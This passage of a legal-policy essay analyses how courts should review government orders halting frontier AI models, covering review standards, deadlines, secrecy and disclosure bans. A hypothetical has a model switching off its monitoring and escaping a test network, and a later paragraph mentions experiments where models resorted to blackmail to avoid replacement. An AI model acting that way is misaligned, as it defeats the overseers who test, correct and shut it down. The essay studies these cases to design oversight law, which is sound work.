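Letting courts consider less drastic means would protect developers from unnecessarily broad orders. For the June 2026 order to Anthropic, a judge with that power might have asked why blocking certain users or adding a safeguard would not have been enough. The seatbelt case already supports such questions. The Michigan Law Review article *Responding to Alternatives* explains that the Supreme Court relied mainly on the same duty to consider alternatives when it blocked the first Trump administration from ending DACA, a program that protects from deportation some immigrants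 who arrived as children. It also finds that courts have no consistent way to decide which alternatives an agency must discuss.

That uncertainty could cause trouble in an emergency, since a developer's lawyers can always propose another alternative. A judge might also approve a safeguard that seemed sensible but did not work. A workable compromise would be for the statute to list a few options, such as restricting access or monitoring users, and require the Secretary to address those and any specific proposal the developer made in writing. The judge would check whether the Secretary's answers were reasonable but would not design a different order.

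Improper motive is the hardest to review quickly. The main precedent, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the evidence could reasonably support adding the question, but ruled against Ross because his stated reason appeared contrived.

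A developer could make a similar argument if officials halted its model to punish criticism or help a competitor. The other kinds of review might miss this abuse, because a skilled lawyer can write a reasonable explanation for a decision made for a bad reason. But courts usually investigate whether an official's stated reasons are the real ones only after a strong showing of bad faith. The census case took more than a year and depended on documents outside the official file. An official may also dislike a company whose model really is dangerous, and lifting the halt because of that motive would endanger the public. It would make sense to require officials to preserve their messages from the first day, and to leave the question of motive for a later hearing unless the early evidence of abuse was very strong.

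### A disputed test result under three standards

Suppose a government laboratory runs a model 40 times on a closed test network. In six runs the model switches off its monitoring software and connects to a computer outside the network. The Secretary halts the model. The developer replies that a technician had left an administrator's password in the test files, which made the escape unrealistically easy. The developer removes the password and repeats the test ten times overnight, and the model stays inside the network every time.

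The developer's ten runs without an escape are weak evidence that the password mattered. The model escaped in 15 percent of the government's runs. If the password made no difference and each run were independent, the chance of ten runs without an escape would be 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 percent. Two hundred clean runs would practically rule out luck, and the judge could then conclude that the password mattered. The two sides could still disagree about whether the test was realistic, because people also leave passwords exposed on real networks.

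Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge would probably uphold the halt if the Secretary had considered the password and given a sensible reason for still relying on the test. The developer could win if the Secretary had ignored its objection, misread the logs, relied on a test of a different model, or failed to explain in the order how an escape in a laboratory pointed to an imminent catastrophe. But the judge could not lift the halt just because the developer's account was more convincing.

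The ordinary rules about evidence could hurt the developer. A court normally considers only the material the official had, and Collyer refused to consider arguments that MetLife had not first raised with the council. If the halt came before the developer could respond, the developer's overnight test would not be in the file. A halt statute should let the developer add evidence that it had no fair chance to submit earlier.

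"Substantial evidence" is a lower standard than it sounds. It means only evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate," according to the definition quoted in the law review article *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*. Six logged escapes would probably meet it, even if the judge doubted that the test was realistic. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1984 that this standard is the same as arbitrary-and-capricious review when a court decides whether the facts support an agency's decision. Senators may therefore have changed less than it appears when they replaced one with the other in Title II. Some versions of the standard are even more deferential. Under the immigration statute, a court can reject the agency's finding only if any reasonable adjudicator "would be compelled" to disagree, as Quarles' *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations*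 explains. A drafter who wants closer scrutiny therefore can't count on the words "substantial evidence" alone to secure it.

Under fresh review, the judge would decide what the test proved. The judge could hear from the technician, appoint an independent expert and have both sides watch a new test. This would be the best way to find out whether the password explained the escapes, but it could take weeks. The judge would also have less technical experience than the officials, and could be wrong.

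The result of fresh review would also depend on exactly what the government had to prove. Suppose the judge hears all the evidence and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the model could escape without the password. In a civil case, the side with the burden of proof normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not.

| Standard | What the judge decides | Likely result at 40 percent |
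|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary and capricious | Whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons | The halt stands if the order dealt with the password |
| Substantial evidence | Whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as enough | The halt stands |
| Fresh review of whether the model can escape | Whether an escape without the password is more likely possible than not | The judge lifts the halt |
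| Fresh review of whether there is a material risk of escape | Whether the risk is large enough to matter | The halt probably stands |

Most people would not want to release a model with a 40 percent chance of being able to escape its developer's control, so the third row would be a bad rule for an emergency. The problem is what the government has to prove, and Congress could change that without making the judge defer to the Secretary. It could also provide deferential review for a challenge in the first few days, and then require a full hearing at which the government must prove to the judge that a material risk exists. The developer could run its test 200 times before the full hearing.

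## How long the court has, and what happens if it does not rule

The time a judge has partly determines how closely the judge can examine the evidence for a halt. Title II gives the court 24 hours and automatically approves the petition if the court has not ruled by then. The deadline and the automatic approval are separate choices. Congress could have kept the deadline and made an undecided petition fail, or it could have given the government temporary control of the company while the judge finished.

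### Why a bank failure seemed to need both

A failing financial company can lose its funding in a day, and the longer a secret court case lasts, the more likely it is to leak. A 24-hour limit makes it more likely that the court will rule before lenders hear about the petition. Automatic approval covers the case where the judge misses that limit. The FDIC would find it hard to arrange a takeover for Sunday night without knowing whether the court would have ruled by then, and automatic approval sets the latest time by which the petition will be decided. It also makes the company bear the risk of a slow court, apparently because Congress thought a late seizure would do more damage than a mistaken one.

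The case for a short deadline is different for AI. If the government must wait for the court before halting anything, the deadline protects the public, and the right number of hours depends on how soon the harm could happen. If an official can impose a provisional order first, the public is already protected while the judge considers the evidence. The deadline then mainly protects the developer, by limiting how long the halt can last without a ruling.

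Automatic approval is harder to justify for AI. A financial company that collapses on Sunday night can't wait for a ruling on Monday. But a judge who needs another day to decide on an AI halt can leave it in place in the meantime, so the law doesn't need to treat the judge's silence as final approval.

### Whether 24 hours is enough notice

Due process requires notice that gives people a real chance to respond. Merrill wrote the draft article attached to his 2013 testimony with Margaret Merrill, a New York lawyer. They think a company could not prepare a coherent defense in 24 hours, though they allow that it depends on the question. A judge might be able to decide in a day whether a company is about to file for bankruptcy, if the evidence is already in hand. Deciding whether future losses will use up its capital could require expert witnesses and involve hundreds of accounting disputes.

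The two sides also have unequal time to prepare. As the Merrills point out, the government can write its briefs well in advance, including its response to the argument that 24 hours is too short for due process. The company may have no warning, so it could lose that argument because it had too little time to prepare it.

The government's best reply is that many companies would have informal warning. The D.C. Circuit observed in a 1996 case that bank regulators have usually discussed their concerns with a bank long before they seize it. But the Merrills cite a count of 21 banks that regulators closed without prior notice in 2009. An AI developer that had spent months discussing test results with officials would be better prepared than one whose model had just done something unexpected.

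The most useful recent decision comes from immigration law. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to a gang. In April officials in Texas gave a group of detainees about 24 hours' notice of their removal, without information on how to contest it. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court held that such notice "surely does not pass muster," but left the lower courts to work out how much notice was enough.

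A halted developer would certainly cite this case, but the comparison has limits. The detainees were in custody and stood to lose their liberty, and the government had said in another case that it could not bring back a man it had wrongly sent to a prison in El Salvador. A large developer has lawyers on staff, knows its own models, and can resume work if it wins. The justices objected to the combination of short notice and missing information, so they did not decide that 24 hours is always too little. The comparison is closer for Title II itself, because a liquidation is permanent.

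In the roughly eleven hours it would have to answer a petition, a developer with good lawyers could probably show that the law did not cover it or that officials had tested the wrong model, but it could not properly contest a difficult technical finding. One day would therefore probably be too short for the developer's only hearing before a long halt, but it could be enough for a first check if a full hearing followed soon afterward.

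In *A.A.R.P.*, the detainees' lawyers asked a trial judge for an emergency order just after midnight on 18 April and appealed that afternoon because he had not ruled. The appeals court thought they had given him only 42 minutes. The Supreme Court counted 14 hours and 28 minutes, and treated his silence as a refusal that the detainees could appeal. A halt statute could similarly let either side appeal when the judge misses the deadline.

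### The Merrills' Article III objection

The Merrills also argue that Title II is unfair to the courts because Congress has used a judge's reputation to make an executive decision look like a judicial one.

They object that Congress chose to involve an Article III court and then prevented it from working like one. The usual objection to bankruptcy laws is different, that Congress has given a judge's work to somebody else. They accept that a seizure enforces public policy rather than settling a private quarrel, so Congress could have left the whole decision to officials. But the judge must decide the fate of an enormous company in a day, which they compare to a law student's take-home exam. A seizure is lawful only if the Secretary has made seven findings. The judge can review only two of them, yet the resulting order authorizes the seizure and so puts the court's authority behind five findings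 it was not allowed to check.

Automatic approval and refiling make this worse, because the Secretary's petition is granted if the judge does not rule in time, and the Secretary can refile if the judge denies it. The Merrills mention refiling only in passing, but it strengthens their argument, because a denial may not settle the matter.

The closest precedent they find is *Hayburn's Case* (1792). Congress had asked federal courts to decide which disabled Revolutionary War veterans should get pensions, but let the Secretary of War overrule them. Most of the Supreme Court's justices, who also sat in lower courts at the time, objected that this turned their rulings into advice. Under Title II the official decides first and the court has to adopt the decision, which the Merrills think makes the court's role equally empty. They also cite a 1959 dissent by Justice William Douglas, who warned against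 making a court "merely an automaton" that stamps the Attorney General's papers.

A judge who shared these concerns could refuse to take part and let the 24 hours run out. The Merrills considered and rejected this option because it would protect the court's dignity but deprive the company of even its one-day hearing.

They admit there is very little precedent on either side. The lack of any similar law makes Title II suspect, but judges presume that laws are valid and like clear authority before striking one down.

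### Replies to the objection

In their 2011 article *Dodd-Frank for Bankruptcy Lawyers*, the law professors Douglas Baird and Edward Morrison found the constitutional objections unpersuasive. According to Law360 (2012), they concluded that Congress has the power to limit review in this way and that doing so is not unprecedented. Law360 also cautioned that many academics had dismissed the challenge to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, before that challenge divided the appeals courts and reached the Supreme Court.

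The Merrills concede the best argument for Baird and Morrison's conclusion, which is that if Congress could have left judges out completely, a company seems no worse off with a judge who has little power. But this does not quite answer the objection, because when Congress does involve the courts in a decision, it has to let them act as courts. In 1792, Congress could have let the Secretary of War award pensions alone, and the justices still refused to have their rulings treated as advice.

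Another reply is that Congress often limits what a particular court may consider. During the Second World War, the government capped prices and prosecuted people who charged more. Some beef sellers wanted to argue at their criminal trial that the cap was invalid. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court held that Congress could keep that argument out of the trial, because the sellers could have taken it to a special court earlier. One court can therefore decide only part of a dispute if another court can decide the rest.

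Title II provides no other court to review the remaining five findings. The Merrills suggest that a judge might save the law by letting the company challenge those findings under the Administrative Procedure Act, without the 24-hour limit. They recognize that the wording of Title II weighs against this suggestion, since a statute that lists what courts may review seems to exclude everything else.

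The government's best case on deadlines is *Miller v. French* (2000). Inmates at an Indiana prison had won a court order about their living conditions. A 1996 law allowed prison officials to ask a judge to end such an order, and automatically suspended the order if the judge did not rule within 30 days, or 90 days with an extension. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the separation of powers. Congress had changed the standard for keeping such orders in force, and the judge could still rule after the deadline and restore the order if it met the new standard.

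*Miller* offers less support for Title II than it first appears to. The justices wrote that a deadline too short for a fair hearing raises a due-process question, which they left open. Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that a deadline too short for the court to do its work could also violate the separation of powers. The deadline in *Miller* was at least 30 times as long as Title II's, and missing it had only a temporary effect.

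### Which parts of the objection survive

After *Miller*, a short deadline alone probably does not violate Article III, although it may violate due process. Limiting the court's review to two questions is also mainly a due-process problem, because the company's complaint is that no court will hear the rest of its case.

Automatic approval is less of a problem for the court than it appears. When time runs out, "the Secretary shall appoint" the receiver, according to the US Code's *Judicial review* (2020). The company again loses its hearing, but the judge does not have to approve anything, and Congress could have let the Secretary make the appointment without a judge in the first place.

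The objection is strongest when automatic approval is combined with refiling. Suppose a judge refuses a petition on Saturday and gives written reasons. The Secretary changes two paragraphs and refiles it on Sunday. The second deadline passes on Monday while the judge is still reading, and the petition is granted automatically. An official has overcome a federal court's reasoned refusal without persuading any judge, which is close to what the justices objected to in 1792. Agencies that lose in court can often correct their reasoning and try again, but they don't normally win the second time just because the judge missed a deadline.

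This part of the objection should worry a drafter most, but it is easy to avoid. A halt statute could omit automatic approval, allow the government to refile only when it has new evidence or has fixed the fault the judge identified, and keep a refusal in force until a judge changes it.

### How fast courts have ruled in urgent disputes

Ordinary courts have sometimes moved very quickly. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A judge heard the companies the next day and declined to block the seizure. Another judge ruled for the companies on 29 April, and the Supreme Court did the same on 2 June.

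The Pentagon Papers case was faster still. The *New York Times* began publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War on 13 June 1971. The government sued on 15 June, and that day a judge ordered the newspaper to stop. He held a hearing, partly behind closed doors, and ruled for the newspaper on 19 June. The Supreme Court heard the case on 26 June and ruled for the newspaper on 30 June. Justice John Harlan, who dissented, complained that his colleagues had been "almost irresponsibly feverish" in handling the case.

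Congress set the deadline in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). A 2024 law would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. TikTok sued on 7 May 2024 and lost in the D.C. Circuit on 6 December. The Supreme Court agreed on 18 December to hear the case, held arguments on 10 January and upheld the law on 17 January, two days before it took effect. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but noted that the Court had only about two weeks to decide the case.

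Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk are the closest example involving a frontier developer. Its contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and Anthropic learned by email the next day. On 6 March a Pentagon official ordered the removal of its products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion.

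Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. It filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. In August she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. By then, the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing the products had already passed, on 2 September.

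On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in part that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, noting that it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

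The table counts days from the lawsuit, or from the seizure in the steel case.

| Dispute | First temporary ruling | First ruling after fuller argument | Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills (1952) | 1 day | 21 days | 55 days |
| Pentagon Papers (1971) | Same day | 4 days | 15 days |
| TikTok (2024–25) | None needed before the first ruling | 213 days | 255 days |
| Anthropic, San Francisco (2026) | 17 days | More than 5 months | None |
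| Anthropic, Washington (2026) | 30 days | 200 days | None |

These courts could order or refuse a temporary pause within a day, but none of them completed a contested case that fast. The quickest rulings depended largely on what the government had the power to do. A dispute over an AI model would depend more on technical facts, which usually take longer to resolve. These were also famous cases with excellent lawyers on both sides, so an ordinary case would probably be slower.

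### Choosing 24 hours, 72 hours or 14 days

Extending the court's deadline from 24 to 72 hours could make the developer's evidence much stronger. In the earlier example of the disputed escape test, the developer finished ten clean runs overnight, but the chance of getting that result by luck was about 20 percent. At the same pace it could finish 30 runs in three nights, and if all of them were clean, the chance of luck would fall below 1 percent. To use the extra time this way, the developer would need the details of the test at the start.

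Fourteen days would also allow an independent expert to check whether the test was realistic. Federal judges already work with this period, because a temporary restraining order issued without notice normally lasts up to 14 days. But if a halt costs the developer $100 million a day, 72 hours costs $300 million and 14 days costs $1.4 billion. An official who wanted to punish a company could do so just by using all the time allowed.

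Congress has found 24 hours too short in another emergency procedure. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 let the Attorney General start urgent surveillance before applying to a secret court, but required the application within 24 hours. Congress extended this deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The deadline applied to the government, which already had the evidence. A developer seeing the evidence for the first time would presumably need at least as long.

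Any limit counted in hours also lets the government gain an advantage by choosing when to file. Suppose it files at 6 p.m. on Friday, 24 December 2027. A 24-hour limit would end on Christmas Day. A 72-hour limit would end on Monday evening and include only one working day, compared with three if the government filed on a Monday evening. Pausing the clock over weekends would prevent this, but it would lengthen the halt if an order was already in force. The statute could let the developer decide whether to pause the clock, since the developer is the party harmed by the delay.

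A drafter could set two deadlines. The judge could have 72 hours to look for obvious mistakes, such as an order against the wrong company, and 14 days to hold a proper hearing on the danger. This would give the developer an early chance to end a baseless halt without making the judge settle a technical dispute in three days.

### What should happen if the judge is late

| If the judge has not ruled | Who gains from delay | How the rule can fail |
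|---|---|---|
| The government's request succeeds | The government | Officials file a huge petition before a holiday and wait |
| The government's request fails | The developer | A dangerous model goes back to work because the judge was ill or had too much to read |
| A short provisional order continues, then ends | The government at first, then the developer | Officials hand over evidence late, or issue a new order when the first one ends |

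The provisional order is the best of these options because neither side wins permanently if the judge does not rule. The surveillance law works in roughly the same way, since emergency surveillance has to stop if the secret court does not approve it within the time allowed.

It would still need protection against the failures in the table. The 14 days should run from the start of the halt, so that officials cannot extend it by withholding evidence. If they hand over the evidence late, the judge should be able to end the order early. A judge should also have to approve any second order on the same facts before it takes effect, which would prevent a chain of short halts.

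The developer could also try to delay a ruling until the order expires, for example by filing thousands of pages on the thirteenth day. The judge should be able to set page limits and to extend the order once, for perhaps seven days, with written reasons. If the assigned judge falls ill, the chief judge should have to assign another before the order expires. There would still be some risk that a dangerous model resumes operating because a court failed to act, but much less than if the halt were refused whenever the court did not rule within 24 hours.

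### Preparing the court in advance

A short deadline is more realistic if the court prepares before any case arrives. The simplest step is to have a judge on duty at all times. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already take turns serving in Washington. But if the schedule were published, the Secretary could wait for the week of a sympathetic judge. To prevent this, the court could train five or six judges and choose one at random when a case arrives.

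Developers would also need lawyers who can see classified evidence, and security clearances can take months. Each large developer could have a few lawyers cleared in advance, but the government controls clearances and would be the opponent in the case. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he disliked, and federal trial judges struck those orders down. A statute could prevent officials from withdrawing a lawyer's clearance during a halt case without the judge's permission.

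Standing technical advisers would help the judge understand the tests. The surveillance court has had a panel of outside advisers since 2015, including some experts in communications technology. Neutral AI experts would be hard to find, because many of the best work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. An adviser who speaks to the judge in private could also effectively decide the case without either side knowing why. The judge should therefore have to share the advice with both sides and let them respond.

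Finally, developers and the government could put basic records on file before any dispute. A developer could record how much computing power it used for each model, which versions are running and how to shut them down, and the government could record its testing methods. Large financial companies already do something similar when they give regulators plans for their own failure. But AI models change so often that a file could be out of date within weeks, and stored details about the most powerful models would attract thieves. An agency or an independent custodian should hold the files until a case begins, because Article III courts decide actual disputes and do not supervise companies before one arises.

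## What is kept secret, and who may be punished for revealing it

Under Title II, the Secretary files the petition under seal, the judge hears it in private, and anyone who recklessly reveals it can go to prison. These rules hide the case from the public while the court decides. A halt statute could also let the government withhold evidence from the developer, or keep the court's ruling from the public after the case ends. Each kind of secrecy needs its own justification. For instance, hiding a case from the public does not protect an intelligence source if the developer's lawyers can read the source's report.

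### Why a leaked petition is dangerous in finance

As the housing market fell in 2007 and 2008, Lehman's lenders demanded more and better collateral. When rumors spread that the firm might be insolvent, they refused to deal with it at all, as Merrill recounts. A leaked Title II petition would be much worse than a rumor, because lenders would learn that the Treasury Secretary considered the company to be in default or close to it. Even a lender who thought the Secretary was wrong would have reason to withdraw before the others did. The company might fail before the judge could refuse the petition, so the company would usually want the case kept secret as much as the government did.

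### Which reasons for secrecy apply to AI

A developer could lose its funding if news of a halt got out, but the news would not usually make the model more dangerous. A drafter who wants to make disclosure a crime therefore needs a different reason.

The most serious danger is that someone might act before the halt takes effect. An employee who opposed it could copy the model's weights, or the company could hurry to release the model. Keeping the petition secret from the public would do little to prevent this, because a petition like Title II's gives notice to the company, which already has the weights. An order that takes effect on delivery, as under the FRONTIER Act, deals with the danger better. The order could also limit who inside the company learns of it until security staff have secured the weights, which should take hours rather than weeks.

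The order might need to be kept from the model itself. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail after reading in company emails that they would be replaced. The scenarios were artificial, but an official who fears the model will resist shutdown could reasonably tell staff not to discuss the order on any system the model can read. This precaution is no longer needed once the model is off, and it does not require prosecuting a newspaper for reporting the order.

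Other reasons justify hiding details but not the order itself. Before the June 2026 order to Anthropic, officials had reportedly found ways to bypass its models' safeguards. Publishing a working method would have helped attackers, but announcing that the models were offline would not. The need to protect intelligence sources also justifies hiding only details. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026), so some of the evidence could come from spies or intercepted messages. The government could black out the passages that would reveal those sources and publish the rest.

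Protecting share prices is a weak reason to keep a halt secret. A halt could greatly reduce the value of a developer and its chip suppliers, but hiding it would let people who knew about it trade on the news while other investors bought at inflated prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can instead suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, although a sudden suspension would reveal that something was wrong.

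Secrecy would also be hard to maintain in practice. If the government stops a model that millions of people use, they will notice within minutes. An internal training run is easier to stop quietly, but engineers would know, and so might a cloud provider whose chips had suddenly gone idle. If each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the news, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent with 20 people and about 87 percent with 200. A criminal ban would have to cut each person's chance to about 0.1 percent to bring the risk for 200 people down to 18 percent. Secrecy might therefore work for a day or two, while few people know, but a drafter should not count on it for longer.

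### Whom the ban reaches, and when it ends

Title II's ban applies to any "person" who recklessly discloses the Secretary's determination, the petition or the fact that the court case is pending. The text of section 5382 on FindLaw contains no exceptions and no end date. Other laws and the Constitution would probably protect some of the people the ban covers.

| Person | What probably limits the ban |
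|---|---|
| Director or employee | The company has a right to oppose the petition, so they must be able to tell its lawyers. A public statement would raise a First Amendment question. |
| Outside lawyer | The same right should cover talking to the client and the court. It is less clear whether it covers an expert witness or a possible buyer. |
| Journalist with a leaked petition | The First Amendment probably protects publication. |
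| Government whistleblower | Reporting to an inspector general is fairly safe. Going to the press is not. |
| Member of Congress | The Constitution protects what members say in Congress, but not a leak to a reporter. |

The Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The next year the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not question him about the meeting, but that the clause did not cover his arrangements to have a private company publish the papers. A member who learned of a secret halt could therefore denounce it on the House floor, though the official who told her might still go to prison.

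Federal whistleblower law generally protects employees who reveal serious wrongdoing, but not if a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from certain flights, because only a regulation prohibited the disclosure. A Treasury employee who leaked a Title II petition would probably lose the same argument, because Title II itself prohibits the disclosure.

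The missing end date matters most to a company that defeats the petition. If the seizure goes ahead, other parts of Title II require reports to Congress and the public, and a court would surely allow disclosures that the same law requires. If the judge refuses the petition and the Secretary gives up, the case is no longer pending, so the company could perhaps mention that there had been one. But the bans on revealing the determination and the petition don't end with the case. Read literally, they would let the government prosecute a director who described the petition in a memoir ten years later. They would also shield an official who had brought a baseless petition.

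### The Merrills' First Amendment objection

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech. The Merrills argue that Title II's ban on disclosure is unprecedented because it punishes a defendant for telling the truth about a contested civil case that the government brought against it. They imagine a President who keeps a list of companies that did not contribute to his re-election campaign. A company on the list receives a petition and decides that its only hope is to tell the press. If it does, its directors could go to prison.

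The government would answer that other proceedings, such as grand juries, are secret too. But a grand jury does not decide guilt, and anyone it charges can offer a defense at a public trial. A Title II hearing is the last one before liquidation becomes inevitable, so the Merrills think the ban is more like closing a trial to the public.

Consent can explain most other kinds of court secrecy. Companies agree to keep a settlement confidential, and people who take government jobs accept limits on what they can reveal. This reasoning would let Congress silence Treasury officials and court staff, but not the directors of a seized company, who never agreed to secrecy.

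The Merrills also argue that the ban is broader than necessary. It applies even if the market already knows a company is insolvent, because the government never has to show that secrecy is needed in a particular case. More fundamentally, the later review they favor would make secrecy unnecessary.

The Merrills acknowledge that the objection may never be tested in finance, and quote Baird and Morrison's observation that the directors of a failing company are probably the last people who would want the news to get out. An AI developer does not have to fear a run in the same way, and publicity might help it, so it might well want to speak. Anthropic publicly disputed the June order. A disclosure ban copied into a halt statute could therefore face a constitutional challenge the first time an official used it.

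Still, the government would have a good case for a very short ban. The Merrills accept that preventing a financial panic is presumably as compelling an interest as protecting a terrorism investigation. A judge might well uphold a 24-hour ban if the government had evidence that a leak would cause a disaster. The Merrills' objection is much stronger against an automatic ban with no end date.

### How courts have treated similar bans

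In 1975 a Virginia newspaper accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a named judge. State law made the investigation confidential, and a court convicted the publisher and fined it $500. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Virginia had argued that publicity could hurt judges' reputations and discourage witnesses, but the justices thought the commission could reduce those risks by guarding its own secrets better. The decision protects people outside the proceeding, including the press, but leaves open whether a state could punish participants for disclosures.

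*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) extended similar protection to the broadcast of an illegally recorded phone call. Someone had recorded two union officials during a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, and a radio host later played the tape on air. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the host because he had played no part in the recording and the subject was of public concern. A reporter who received a leaked halt petition but had not helped to steal it could rely on this case. The government would reply that publishing neither story risked a catastrophe, and that two of the six justices in the majority stressed in a separate opinion that their view was narrow. The government would have a stronger case if the leak revealed how to bypass a model's safeguards than if it revealed only the halt.

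Participants have less protection. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), a Florida reporter had told a grand jury what he knew about possible wrongdoing by local officials. He wanted to write about the subject, but a state law forbade him ever to reveal his testimony. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Florida could not enforce this ban after the grand jury's term had ended, partly because he already had the information before he testified. By the same logic, a developer should be free to discuss its own test results, but it could not rely on *Butterworth* to publish evidence it saw only because the government showed it in court. The case is more useful on timing, because it counts against a ban that continues after the reason for it has gone.

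The Merrills' closest comparison is with national security letters, which let the FBI demand customer records from a communications company and forbid the company to reveal the request. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York held that the government must go to court if the recipient objects, and must show a good reason to think disclosure could cause harm. The recipient would have 10 days to object, the government would then have 30 days to go to court, and the judge would have 60 days to rule. Congress adopted a similar procedure in 2015.

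Those time limits add up to 100 days, which would be much too long for a halt, since a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45. Secrecy can also last for years, as it did in the dispute behind *Doe v. Mukasey*. The internet company's owner received his letter in 2004, could not identify himself as the recipient until 2010, and could not reveal everything the FBI had asked for until 2015.

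### The public's access to the court file

The public normally has a right to see court records. The federal courts in Washington use a test from a 1980 case, *United States v. Hubbard*, that weighs the public's need for a document against the harm of releasing it. In *John Doe Co. v. CFPB*, several companies under investigation by the consumer finance regulator asked the district court in Washington to keep their case confidential, and submitted sworn statements about the business they expected to lose. The judge refused to seal the whole case but withheld the companies' names while the investigation continued, according to a case summary by Midpage (2016).

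This kind of compromise would be difficult for an AI halt. There are so few frontier developers that readers could probably identify an unnamed one from the size of its training run. But the court could still publish the legal arguments and the general nature of the danger while withholding the technical details.

Congress can override the ordinary right of access by statute, as it did in Title II. A newspaper would then have to rely on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to attend criminal trials in 1980, and several appeals courts have extended it to civil cases. The D.C. Circuit has been more reluctant to apply it outside criminal proceedings, so a newspaper's case there would be uncertain.

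### What a developer can tell investors

Securities law could require a developer to disclose information that a disclosure ban forbids it to reveal. American companies with publicly traded shares must report certain events, including the appointment of a receiver, within four business days. They do not have to announce all important news immediately, but they must not mislead investors about it. Private companies also must not mislead investors when they sell shares.

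A 24-hour ban on disclosure would rarely cause a problem, because a company could usually wait a day, but a ban of several weeks could. Suppose the government secretly halts a developer's main training run on 1 March, and the developer is due to sell $5 billion of new shares on 8 March. Telling the buyers that the model is on schedule would be fraud, and telling them about the halt would break the ban. The developer could postpone the sale, but investors would ask why, and some would guess the reason.

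The SEC already partly solves a similar problem. Public companies must report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. They can delay the report for up to 30 days if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the delay for up to another 30 days, and for a final 60 in extraordinary circumstances. A halt statute could include a similar delay and protect a company from lawsuits over silence the law required. The protection should not cover false statements, and the company should not be able to sell shares during the delay. Otherwise, investors who bought shares in that period would lose money because of the government's secrecy.

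### Evidence the developer may not see

Title II does not expressly let the Secretary withhold evidence from the company. But an AI halt might depend on classified intelligence, some of which the government would want to withhold, and the developer could not correct mistakes in evidence it had not seen.

The main precedents come from the D.C. Circuit, which would hear most appeals over AI halts under the current bills. In 1999 the State Department added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group with an office in Washington, to its list of terrorist organizations without warning the group. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the court held that the department should have told the group it was considering the listing, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The department could withhold the classified evidence,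 and could delay the warning if it showed a particular need for delay.

The court applied similar rules to a business in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the Navy. President Obama ordered it to sell them, citing national security. The judges held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, though they did not question whether the wind farms were a threat.

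The same court reaffirmed these rules in August 2026. The Defense Department had listed Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that the department should first have given Hesai notice of its unclassified material and a real chance to respond. Although Hesai won, the court left the listing in place while the department reconsiders it, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *一审判决被推翻！禾赛科技告赢美国国防部* (2026). A developer could likewise remain halted even after proving that officials had unlawfully withheld evidence.

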